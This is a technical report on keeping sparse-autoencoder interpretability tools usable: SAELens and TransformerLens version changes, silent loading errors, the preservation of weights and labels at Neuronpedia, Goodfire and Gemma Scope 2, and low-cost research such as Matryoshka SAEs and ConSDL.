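SAELens is an open-source Python library for training, loading and analyzing SAEs. TransformerLens briefly had its own SAE class, but Meyer removed it in *TransformerLens 2.0* and sent users to SAELens. The SAELens readme lists Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its maintainers. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes Chanin as the library's active developer and says that SAELens belongs to the same organization as Neuronpedia.

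Most SAELens users need only one function, `from_pretrained`. They type a release name and an identifier, such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`, and it downloads the files from Hugging Face. A loader written for the releasing group's format then converts the weights and settings to the library's own format, and the user gets an object with the same `encode` and `decode` functions as every other SAE. Anyone with SAEs in an unsupported format can write a custom loader, and the maintainers ask people to contribute the good ones, which saves others from having to work out the format again.

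Keeping the code usable depends on somebody writing the loader. Goodfire released its Llama SAEs on 10 January 2025 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and SAELens added support for them on 27 October (SAELens, 2025, *Releases*). For more than nine months, anyone who wanted to use these SAEs, including the one that is the main artifact in the worked entry, had to find or write other loading code.

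The `encode` and `decode` functions accept any PyTorch tensor of the right width (PyTorch is the library most researchers use to write neural networks, and a tensor is an array of numbers). So the activations can come from TransformerLens, NNsight, Transformers or a few lines of the user's own code. If development of TransformerLens stopped, users might have to rewrite their code for collecting activations, but they could keep their SAE code.

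The same freedom makes mistakes easy. In the documentation, the SAELens maintainers give an SAE random numbers in place of activations, 2,304 per token as in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE encodes them without raising an error, because it only needs a tensor of the right width.

### What version 6 broke and what it bought

SAELens has changed fast. The release list in piwheels' *sae-lens* runs from version 0.1.0 in April 2024 to 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025, with about 140 releases in between. There were six new major versions in those fifteen months, and a new major version by convention means that users' old code may break. Work on the library continued after Google DeepMind's team announced that it was cutting back on SAEs, and the first trial release of version 6 came out a month after the announcement, on 26 April 2025.

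In the migration guide for SAELens version 6, the maintainers apologize for the inconvenience and explain what users have to change. People who only load SAEs, which the maintainers expected to be most users, have to change almost nothing. `from_pretrained` used to return an SAE, its settings and a table of how often each latent was active, and now it returns just the SAE. The maintainers kept the old form working, with a warning.

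People who train SAEs had more to change. The SAE settings moved into a separate block, and about a dozen older options disappeared, including "ghost grads", a technique for reviving latents that never become active. Anyone who wants to reproduce an SAE's original training exactly may therefore need version 5. Some defaults also changed for JumpReLU SAEs, the kind with learned thresholds used in Gemma Scope. The starting threshold went from 0.001 to 0.01, and a setting that controls how easily thresholds move during training went from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who ports an old training script that relies on these defaults will get a somewhat different SAE without seeing an error message. Migration notes are most valuable for changes like these, because checking that the code runs won't reveal them.

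In return, each type of SAE got its own class with its own options, and the training code no longer assumed that the model was a language model. The maintainers wanted to make new types easy to add, and several followed within months:

| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Matryoshka SAEs, trained so that the first few thousand latents can rebuild the activations on their own |
| 27 October 2025 | Temporal SAEs |
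| By January 2026 | Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time; Anthropic's version of JumpReLU training |
| April 2026 | SynthSAEBench-16k, a test set of 16,000 artificial features whose true directions are known |

The last of these comes from *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new types would have been much harder to add to version 5, but the record at least fits the maintainers' stated aim.

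Old types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) have stayed usable too. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* marks the standard, TopK and gated types as legacy and recommends others, but still explains how to train them. The maintainers have also reduced the number of formats that have to work in future. For example, a BatchTopK SAE learns by keeping the largest activations across a batch of texts. If it were used in that form, its latents for one text could depend on the other texts in the batch. SAELens therefore saves it as a JumpReLU SAE with fixed thresholds, which removes the problem and needs no extra loading code.

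On 26 September 2025, ten weeks after version 6 came out, the maintainers fixed a mistake in how the refactored code converted TopK SAEs saved by older versions, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). It is unclear from the notes whether the mistake had caused a crash or wrong numbers. The documentation is also inconsistent in places. The training page gives the new command for starting a run near the top and the old one further down. These are small problems while the library is actively developed, but nobody would fix them if it were abandoned.

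### A silent error, worked through

With version 3 in April 2026, TransformerLens stopped reimplementing models and began attaching hook points to Hugging Face's implementations through a short adapter for each architecture. This should remove a class of bugs, but it also changed the numbers users get by default.

When the older class, `HookedTransformer`, loaded a model, it usually adjusted the weights so that the entries of each activation vector averaged zero. This made some analyses simpler and didn't change the predictions of models like GPT-2, where every layer already subtracts the average before using the activations. The replacement class, `TransformerBridge`, leaves the weights unchanged. The TransformerLens developers call this the biggest behavioral change in the release. Users who need the old numbers can restore them with `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

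For example, one person might train an SAE on centered activations, and another might later load it with version 3's defaults. For simplicity, suppose the activation vectors have three entries. One latent equals the first entry if that entry exceeds 1, and is zero otherwise. It is meant to detect texts that end in a bracket.

| Text | Raw activations | Centered activations | Latent on centered | Latent on raw |
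|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a bracket | (4, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| Doesn't | (5, 6, 4) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 5 |

The latent works perfectly on the centered activations, but on the raw ones it activates for both texts, and more strongly for the wrong one. Nothing crashes, because the vectors have the right length, and the model writes the same text as before.

Now suppose the researcher compares the latent with a linear probe. They train the probe afresh on whatever activations the software provides, so it can adapt. With the weights (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) it subtracts the average by itself and scores the two texts 2 and 0, which is exactly right. The researcher concludes that the probe has beaten the SAE again, when in fact the loading code was at fault. An error like this hurts the method whose weights are frozen and largely spares a baseline that somebody retrains, so tests of old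 SAEs are biased against them whenever the code has drifted. (Real latents read thousands of entries, and the damage would usually be less complete.)

It would also be a mistake to feed centered activations to an SAE trained without centering, and the SAELens maintainers advise people to turn centering off when they train one. An SAE's users therefore need to know how the software processed the model's weights, as well as the SAE's hook point.

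### Checking activations against other code

The easiest protection is still a test against stored values. A group that publishes an SAE can include a short text, a few of the activations at the hook point, and the latents that should be active, with their values. In the example above, this test would fail immediately. If nobody stored these values, checking the reconstruction error is a fair substitute, because an SAE given the wrong activations will usually reconstruct them much worse than reported.

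The best time to make such a test is while the original code still runs. The developers who added Temporal SAEs to SAELens did this, and included an end-to-end comparison with the original implementation. Running tests takes resources, though. The SAELens release notes from that autumn show that the maintainers repeatedly tried to keep their test server from running out of disk space. The TransformerLens developers ask people in *Contributing* to use tiny models where possible, and they check large ones separately, one at a time.

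Comparisons also need some tolerance, because different programs round numbers in different places. The TransformerLens developers tell rounding from a bug by repeating the comparison with both programs in double precision. A difference caused by rounding shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug stays about the same. Mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, need more care. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* notes that a tiny error can send a token to a different part, after which the outputs differ a lot.

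Several tools now have built-in checks. Nnterp, which gives NNsight the same names for every model, tests each model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to one, and that changing an activation changes the output. Dumas reports that these tests caught the Transformers 4.54 change on the first day, but describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees. They would probably miss a centering error, which doesn't change any shapes.

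TransformerLens compares each new adapter with the Hugging Face model, but its developers have disabled the full-model tests for the older `HookedTransformer` class because of a fault in the test system. They warn that changes to the class are "essentially untested at the acceptance level". Larson intends to remove the class in the next major version. Many older SAE notebooks presumably depend on it, and they will need to be ported or run with an old version of the library.

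The most ambitious effort is interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released on 31 August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standardized hook points that work across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so one name refers to the same place in every model. This matters for SAEs because each one is tied to the exact place in the model whose activations it was trained on. Neuronpedia checked more than 50 models by comparing interp-engine's outputs with those of other interpretability engines and Transformers. It published the scripts and promised to rerun the comparisons periodically.

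Along the way, the developers found several incorrect outputs in other engines and helped to fix them. This is a good reason to compare tools with one another, but it is also slightly alarming, since researchers had presumably been using those engines. Lin doesn't name the engines or give the size of the errors in the post, so readers can't tell from it whether any published SAE results need to be rechecked.

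Comparing engines can't replace a stored test for each SAE. Two engines that use the same code will both have its faults. An SAE also needs activations that match the ones in its training data, even if the program that produced those had a quirk that everyone has since corrected.

The claims about accuracy and speed also come from the tools' makers. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers for one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a generation about seven times faster in a demonstration on the same model. *vLLM-Lens* reports that its rival tool is 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single graphics processor, though its developers expect a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. Each group chose its own comparison. Even the lower figures would matter for the remaining uses of SAEs if they hold up, because running the model over the data accounts for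 most of the computation in searching a dataset for odd patterns.

### Old environments and new maintainers

Repeating an old result requires a pinned environment, which lists the exact version of every package and is installed separately from everything else on the machine. InterpKit's developers recommend a separate installation for similar reasons; their tool is a newer one for running interpretability methods on Hugging Face models. Pinning takes almost no effort at the time but is very hard to do later, when nobody remembers which versions they had.

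How well pinning works depends on the use. Searching datasets for flaws needs only an old model and its SAE, so a frozen environment could work for years, until new hardware no longer supports the old version of PyTorch. But investigating a new model may require a newer version of Transformers than the frozen environment contains. So a group that wants to keep both uses should keep two environments, a frozen one for the old model and its SAE, and a current one that it tests after each upgrade.

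Somebody has to run those tests, and maintainers leave. TransformerLens is an encouraging case. Larson began contributing in the fall of 2025 and took over as main maintainer in February 2026, when Bryce Meyer needed to step back. Meyer, who had designed most of version 3, stayed available for questions, and the release came out two months later. The handover would surely have been harder if Meyer had already left. SAELens officially has four maintainers, but in January 2026 only Chanin was named as actively developing it. It also benefits from a close relationship with Neuronpedia, though that relationship becomes a single point of failure if Neuronpedia runs into trouble.

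The code for collecting activations is fairly safe, because newer methods need it too. Chanin and colleagues describe an update to circuit-tracer, a library for tracing how a model's learned features affect one another. It can now use NNsight to run any Transformers model for which somebody writes a simple mapping, and it has dozens of new tests. In the same post, Neuronpedia reported using NNsight for several models. By August it was running all its production work, including methods unrelated to SAEs, on interp-engine. People working on those methods will maintain the hook points, but they have no reason to fix the code that converts a TopK SAE from 2024. So if maintainers have only a few hours for SAEs, they should spend them on the loaders and their tests.

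## How are trained weights, data and hosted services kept available?

Losing an SAE's weights is worse than losing the code that loads them. A programmer can rewrite the code from the published equations, but if the weights are lost, someone must train the SAE again, and the new one will probably have different latents in a different order. Existing notes on a particular latent, such as latent 44,447, would then be useless.

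### What it would take to make them again

For the original Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used about 15% as much computing power as Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers. They produced more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, though they think many of the latents overlap. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less computing power.

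The finished weights are tiny by comparison. A trillion parameters at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk, and people who only want to use the SAEs don't need the 110 petabytes. So keeping the weights costs very little compared with making them.

SAE weights are hard to use on their own. People also want a label for each latent and a list of texts that activate it. For Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia built these lists by running 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each through the model, or about 1.3 million tokens in total. That is a modest amount for anyone already running a 70-billion-parameter model.

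Labeling the latents takes another round of computation. For an earlier SAE, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* used Claude to write each label from texts that activated the latent, some strongly and some weakly. It then scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell a text that activates the latent from one that doesn't. This takes at least one language model call per latent, or tens of millions of calls for a suite the size of Gemma Scope. The labels were also uneven in quality. Goodfire found that many of the most influential latents are active on punctuation or special tokens, and that Claude tended to describe the token and miss the contextual information the latent carried.

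Anyone with an SAE's weights and the language model can recompute the activation records and write new labels from them, but the weights can't be recovered from the labels. The language model belongs in the archive too, since an SAE for Gemma 2 can't be used without Gemma 2.

### Neuronpedia opens its code and data

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was also a game, in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the team closed the game, although people were using it, and turned to serving researchers.

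On 31 March 2025, Neuronpedia published its code under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and change it. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) also announced more than 4 terabytes of data for download, including everything public on the site at the time. The data covered 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and other features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. The release came days after the DeepMind team announced its decision about SAEs, but the post does not connect the two, and the work had started two months earlier.

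Those two months are a rare public record of how much time such a step takes. The database design had been changing from week to week, which is fine for a private website but not for one that strangers will install. The team therefore put most major changes on hold while it cleaned up and documented the code. Lin also expected to be more cautious about changing the database from then on, because other people's copies would depend on it.

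People can run the whole Neuronpedia site on their own hardware or a rented server, privately if they like, and load their own SAEs into it. The server that runs the language models is separate from the website, so they can replace it with another that accepts the same requests. Someone with a new kind of SAE can use the available tools to export its activations, explanations and metadata, which Neuronpedia can then add to the public collection for others to import.

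Lin acknowledged that the code might be too poorly documented or organized for outsiders to use. The import and export tools were unfinished, and tests for all the services were still on the to-do list. By June 2026, 98 people or groups had copied the code on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects. That is encouraging, but the copies don't include the terabytes of data, and the readme lists a local database as optional, so we can't tell from the count whether a second working Neuronpedia exists.

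The data may have gaps too. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, from 2025, describes exports of everything on the site as publicly available. But in March 2026, Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offered full exports only for "some SAEs" and said the rest would be added gradually, or within about 48 hours for anyone who emailed. The page may have been out of date, but a group that relies on the exports should still check that they include its SAE. It should also download a copy, because Neuronpedia keeps the exports in its own cloud storage, and an unpaid bill could make both the site and the exports unavailable.

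In 2026 Neuronpedia advertised more than 5 terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Chanin and colleagues counted over 64 million latents that it had added from Gemma Scope 2. Researchers can browse latents, search for the ones most active on a given text, steer models, and trace how latents affect one another. The newest post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, dates from 15 October 2026, so the service is still active.

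That post and most of the tools at the top of the home page are about methods other than SAEs, such as the Jacobian Lens and natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. This probably helps keep the SAEs online, because their latents share servers and staff with methods that people are excited about. A website that served only a deprioritized method would have trouble justifying its servers. But SAEs also have to compete with the newer methods for computing time. Neuronpedia already saves the result of every search and steering request, because recomputing it would take about ten seconds, and much longer when the GPUs are busy.

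### Goodfire's weights outlast its service

Goodfire took a commercial route. In September 2024 it opened a demo that let people chat with Llama 3 8B, see which latents had contributed to an answer, and turn them up or down. It then launched Ember, a programming interface similar to a paid service. In January 2025 it released the weights of two newer SAEs. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 19 and has about 91 latents active per token, while the one for Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in the worked entry, has about 121. Balsam and colleagues hoped the weights would speed up interpretability research, and pointed users to Ember for documentation and examples.

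In February 2026 Goodfire added a note to its 2024 post saying it had deprecated the demo and the interface. "Deprecated" can mean anything from discouraged to switched off, and the company gave no details, but neither is now a reliable basis for a project.

In September 2026 Goodfire still listed both SAEs on Hugging Face, with 64 recent downloads of the SAE for the smaller model and 55 of the one for the larger model. A company would probably not keep a 70-billion-parameter model running for the public with so little use, but leaving the SAE weights online costs Goodfire almost nothing. The weights in *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* are a single 4.3-gigabyte file.

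The SAE behind the original demo isn't among the six models on Goodfire's Hugging Face page. It was trained on Llama 3 8B, an older model than Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire may well have kept a copy, but the public could only ever use this SAE through the demo.

Users mainly lost convenience when Goodfire's service ended in February 2026. Goodfire had offered three ways to find latents worth changing. With Auto Steer, users described the behavior they wanted, and the software chose and adjusted the latents. Users could also search the latents by meaning, or compare two datasets to see which latents distinguished them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can still steer the model and run the dataset comparison, which is essentially the procedure in the worked entry for spurious correlations. Auto Steer is harder to replace because it relied on Goodfire's own software to choose the latents.

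The hardware needed to run Llama 3.3 70B limits who can use it. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, which is more than most graphics processors can hold. A student who used to send requests to Goodfire's servers now needs several processors or access to someone else's server.

Neuronpedia hosts the larger SAE. It added the SAE in autumn 2025 "by popular demand", with activation records, new labels and searches, and turned on steering on 22 November, about three months before Goodfire's notice. The stated reason was demand from researchers, so the timing looks like luck rather than a planned handover. The replacement is also limited. At launch, users could send at most four prompts at a time, of up to 256 tokens each, which is enough to investigate a strange answer but not to search a training set for flaws.

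Labels have been preserved least well. In August 2026, the download page for the smaller SAE, Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, still sent readers to Ember for the labels, half a year after Goodfire had deprecated Ember. Some of the larger SAE's labels evidently survive elsewhere, since Jiang and colleagues used them. Neuronpedia generated new labels with a different model, but not for every latent. Latent 44,447 has the label "file transfer and examples", from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the page for latent 44,478 had no explanation, only a button for generating one. The new labels are fine for exploring, but they are less help to someone checking an older paper that identifies a latent only by Goodfire's description and not by its number.

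Goodfire also left harmful latents out of the files, and safety researchers have to email the company to ask for them. Access to the latents that matter most for some safety work therefore depends on a company answering questions about a product it has retired. The larger SAE's settings are missing too. Its Neuronpedia page, *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf*, shows "No Configuration Found" where they should be, and the loading code has to supply them.

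### Gemma Scope 2

Google's documentation says that the original Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues made for Gemma 2, remains available. But the models researchers want to study keep changing, and SAEs made for Gemma 2 don't transfer to a model with a different internal layout. Google DeepMind released a new suite for Gemma 3 in December 2025.

McDougall and colleagues believe it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far. They hope safety researchers will use it to debug unexpected behavior and audit AI agents. They also list published work that used the first suite, on hallucination, finding secrets a model knows, and training safer models.

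It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base version and a chat version. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately), and the residual stream, which carries the running total from layer to layer. The standard choices are about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, with few or many active at once. Four depths in each model have a wider range, up to about a million latents.

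Much of the suite consists of variants of SAEs rather than SAEs in the strict sense. A transcoder is trained to imitate what an MLP computes, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it is given. Researchers can use transcoders to follow a chain of steps through the model. Crosscoders share one set of latents among several layers. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, which combine both approaches.

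The negative results of March 2025 influenced the new suite. Smith and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning SAEs on some chat data after training them on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues did this for every chat model in the release, using the Gemma models' answers to real users' prompts. They also used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had considered promising because it reduces a known fault in which one latent takes over part of what another should represent.

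In its announcement, Google DeepMind repeats that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and hopes that the suite will be useful to the community anyway. Training a trillion parameters' worth of SAEs and their relatives could seem to contradict this, but the technical paper's list of open problems is consistent with it, because the team is interested in debugging and tracing computations and less enthusiastic about new SAE designs.

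The team adapted its existing training code and mostly kept the old methods, and one person, Callum McDougall, led most of the project. So the suite took an enormous amount of computing power but seems to have needed relatively little new research on SAEs, apart from the multi-layer models. A lab with plenty of computing power can work this way, but a university group that had cut back on a method probably couldn't.

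The release is therefore good evidence that the team saw some remaining value in SAEs, but not that the March verdict was wrong. The paper evaluates how well the SAEs rebuild activations, how often latents are active and how easily a language model can explain them, but none of these evaluations compares SAEs with a linear probe. One of the problems it suggests others work on is finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. The release also doesn't show that anyone will use it, although the first suite's record gives some reason to expect that people will.

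Users of Gemma Scope 2 get a better package than Goodfire's. Each SAE comes with a configuration file giving its exact sparsity, and the download page, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends a size and sparsity level for people who don't know which to choose. Its one weakness is that the contact address is McDougall's own email rather than a shared one. The labels again took longer than the weights. At the end of January 2026, Neuronpedia was still preparing them for some of the models and expected to finish in mid-February.

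### Which form to choose

These cases involve four forms of preservation, which suit different budgets.

| Form | What it preserves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a public host | The ability to run the SAE on any text, and to recompute activation records and labels | Almost nothing to keep; users pay for hardware to run the language model | The host removes the file, the language model becomes unavailable, or the settings were never written down |
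| Data dump | Labels and activation records as they stood on one date | A few terabytes of storage, and some work to export | It is incomplete or out of date, or the only copy sits with the organization that made it. It can't be used on new text |
| Hosted service | Immediate access for people without hardware or programming skills | Servers, graphics processors and staff for as long as it runs | The operator runs out of money or changes plans, and every user loses access together |
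| Self-hostable service | The interface, so that others can restart it | About two months of preparation for Neuronpedia, then documentation and caution about changes | Nobody has the skills, hardware or data to run a copy, or the code stops working |

Groups should save the weights first, because they are cheap to store and everything else depends on them. A group with another afternoon to spare should add a plain text file of labels and a page of settings. Goodfire's experience suggests that these are easy to forget while a service is running, because the service supplies them and nobody notices that they are missing from the download.

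Hosted services are especially useful for discovery, when someone wants to look through latents before deciding whether SAEs are worth any effort. But the people who run one should assume it will close and export its labels, activation records and settings on a schedule. They should keep dated copies because labels can change. In autumn 2025, for example, Neuronpedia refreshed many Gemma Scope labels with a new method built around reasoning models. The new labels may well be better, but researchers who used the old ones will need them to check their work.

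Someone outside the original group should also test the backup by downloading the files onto a clean machine, loading one SAE without help, and looking up the label of a latent that is active on a test sentence. If an outsider had tried this with Goodfire's smaller SAE while Ember was still running, they would have found that the labels weren't in the download, and Goodfire could still have added them easily.

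## What research is worth continuing at low cost, and who does it?

An archived SAE can still do what it already does, but finding out whether a better one is possible takes research. A full research program would try to make SAEs give the complete and reliable account of a model's concepts that people once hoped for. A much smaller maintenance agenda would keep the known uses working on current models and investigate, with little effort, whether the main flaws can be fixed. A project fits this agenda if one or two people could finish it in a few months and the result might change an entry in the record of scoped uses.

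The case for keeping such an agenda is that it's unclear which of its problems can be fixed. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell the fundamental problems with SAEs from the fixable ones, so they couldn't say which flaws future SAEs would still have. This uncertainty is a fairly good reason for somebody to keep following the method, though a poor one for keeping a whole team on it.

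### What the DeepMind team would still work on

Smith and colleagues want researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. An SAE scores better on this trade-off if it reconstructs activations equally well with fewer active latents. A better score doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful, and it can even come from a flaw, as feature absorption (below) shows. Researchers are tempted to pursue it because they can measure both sparsity and reconstruction automatically.

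They would rather see work on the flaws that hold SAEs back in practical tasks. They recommend taking a known flaw, working out its cause, trying a fix, and checking that the flaw has shrunk. They also ask whether other ways of clustering features or learning a dictionary (a set of directions) could replace SAEs at a lower upfront cost. Somebody who has given up on finding a model's true concepts, and just wants a tool for noticing odd things, can accept some loss of quality for that lower cost.

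The March post contains a small project of this kind, the penalty on latents that are active on too many tokens. Such latents often seem uninterpretable. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, the usual sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the $p_i$, so it doesn't matter whether a few latents account for most of the activity. The team added a squared term:

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

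Here $p_0$ sets the frequency above which the extra term dominates. The change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

It is harder to say whether this made the SAE better. Suppose $p_0$ is 10% and an obscure latent is active on 40% of tokens. Its penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the SAE splits it into two equally obscure latents, each active on 20% of tokens, the total penalty falls to 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, but nobody understands the model any better. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be happening. They also say that some frequent latents may be meaningful, and that they hadn't tried the new SAEs on steering or probing.

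The same work produced a better way to score interpretability. In the usual test, a language model reads a latent's label and predicts how strongly the latent will respond to new texts. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the real values, averaged over latents. An SAE could do well on this average with a huge number of latents for particular word pairs, while a few uninterpretable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active exposes the problem. This takes almost no extra computing, so any group that maintains SAEs could adopt it.

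### Fine-tuning an SAE on chat data

Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE that was trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it for a chat model. If such an SAE already exists, this takes only a short extra training run.

The team compared this fine-tuning with training from scratch on chat data alone and generally found no significant difference on their probing task. They also tried several variations on the fine-tuning. They started from the base model's SAEs and from the chat model's, and tried resuming from an earlier point in training so that the total number of steps matched. In other runs they reset some of the latents to random values, in case the existing ones were all in use and couldn't adapt to chat. They also added the prompts from the probing experiment to the training mix. None of these changes made a clear difference to the probes. Starting from the base model's SAEs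 gave a slightly better interpretability score, as long as the team didn't reset any latents.

These null results might mean that the details don't matter, or that the experiment couldn't detect the differences. Smith and colleagues suspect that their setup was very noisy and that a larger probing dataset might have separated the methods. They also used only one task and one model. Still, the recipe is a sensible default because it takes less compute than retraining, and nobody has shown that retraining does better. When a developer releases a new chat version of an old base model, a maintainer could presumably adapt the existing SAE, but they would have to check the labels again because fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to.

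### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Feature absorption is a flaw in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to some examples of it because more specific latents respond instead. Chanin, the main developer of SAELens, is the first author of *A Is for Absorption*, which studied this flaw. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a funding proposal for a related study, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom say Chanin's paper showed that the sparsity objective encourages a "gerrymandering" of information.

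A toy example shows why. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction $\mathbf{a}$ of length 1, and marks dogs by adding a direction $\mathbf{d}$, also of length 1 and at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$. A text about a cat then has the activation $\mathbf{a}$, and one about a dog has $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$. An SAE with two latents can describe these texts in two ways:

| Solution | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active on the cat text | Active on the dog text |
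|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $\mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{d}$ | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Absorbed | $\mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ | 1 | 2 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the absorbed one uses one fewer latent on every dog text. This avoids the penalty $\lambda$, so training pushes the model toward it. Latent 1 now means "animal, unless it's a dog". Its strongest examples are all animals, so a person or a language model would still label it "animal", and anyone who used it to detect animals would miss every dog. This does less harm in discovery, because a researcher looking through the latents would still come across both ideas.

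Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the loss so that absorption usually stops paying. They put the latents in a fixed order, and the first few have to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. With the sparsity penalty used earlier, the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

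where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, ending with the whole SAE.

In the example, let $\mathcal{M}$ contain 1 and 2. On a dog text, latent 1 of the separate solution produces $\mathbf{a}$ and misses $\mathbf{d}$, an error of 1. In the absorbed solution latent 1 is inactive, and the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the error by 1 and saves $\lambda$, so it is no longer worthwhile if $\lambda$ is below 1. Putting the dog latent first could avoid this, but the SAE would then do badly on cats. As long as other animals are common enough in the data, "animal" will come first.

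Smith and colleagues called this a fairly incremental change. It is a good model for the maintenance agenda because it addresses a specific problem by adding a few terms to the loss, and it needs no new theory of what SAEs find. But it also has a drawback, which appeared in a comparison made for a different purpose.

### Getting the same latents twice

Retraining a lost SAE is unlikely to bring back the old latents, because different random starting values can produce substantially different ones even with the same data and settings. This variation also makes it less clear that any one latent reflects something in the model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to fix it in *Beyond SAEs* with a method called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL).

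An ordinary SAE's encoder estimates how much of each latent is present in a single pass, and the estimates are often poor. Choi and colleagues suspect that learning directions from poor estimates is part of what makes training runs diverge. They remove the encoder and instead search for good values separately for each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{f} \geq 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

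The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the values, which keeps most of them at zero but also makes the others too small. After 30 steps of this search, the method therefore takes five more to adjust the nonzero values without the penalty. It then updates the directions, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

Both additions were necessary in a test on Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents. Without either, 9,767 latents never became active. Adjusting the values fixed that, but 3,191 latents were then near-duplicates of others. Adding the penalty on similar directions removed the near-duplicates.

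Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two small language models and two small vision models, with three SAE sizes and three sparsity levels for each. They matched latents from different runs and measured how similar their directions were, where 1 means identical. ConSDL averaged 0.84, 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of SAE, but the strongest competitor was only 1.9% behind. They also measured whether matched latents were active on the same inputs. ConSDL had a clearer lead there, with a correlation 13.3% better than the best competitor's, at 0.78.

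The next table gives some of their results for the vision model CLIP, again with 12,288 latents, about 128 of them active at a time. Times are in microseconds per token on one H100 graphics processor and exclude running CLIP itself. The last two columns show how well classifiers using one or five latents did on six image datasets, and higher numbers are better.

| Method | Time to train | Time to use | Similarity between runs | One latent | Five latents |
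|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1.68 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| iSAE | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| ConSDL | 8.77 | 8.04 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Matryoshka SAEs were the least consistent here and took about twice as long to train as standard ones. Their classifiers were slightly worse, though about as good as the others on the language models. A maintainer may therefore have to weigh absorption, which is worse for anyone relying on a single latent as a detector, against inconsistency, which is worse for someone trying to reproduce an old result.

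ConSDL doesn't meet the DeepMind team's request for SAEs that need less compute. On Pythia-160M, it took about 11 times as long to train as a standard SAE of the same size and nearly 60 times as long to use. The longer training is manageable at this scale, since the experiment's 500 million tokens would take roughly an hour and a half instead of eight minutes, plus the time to run the language model. Slow use is more of a problem for searching datasets, because ConSDL has to run on every text. It needs about 1,300 million operations per token, whereas Pythia-160M itself needs around 320 million by the usual rule of two per parameter.

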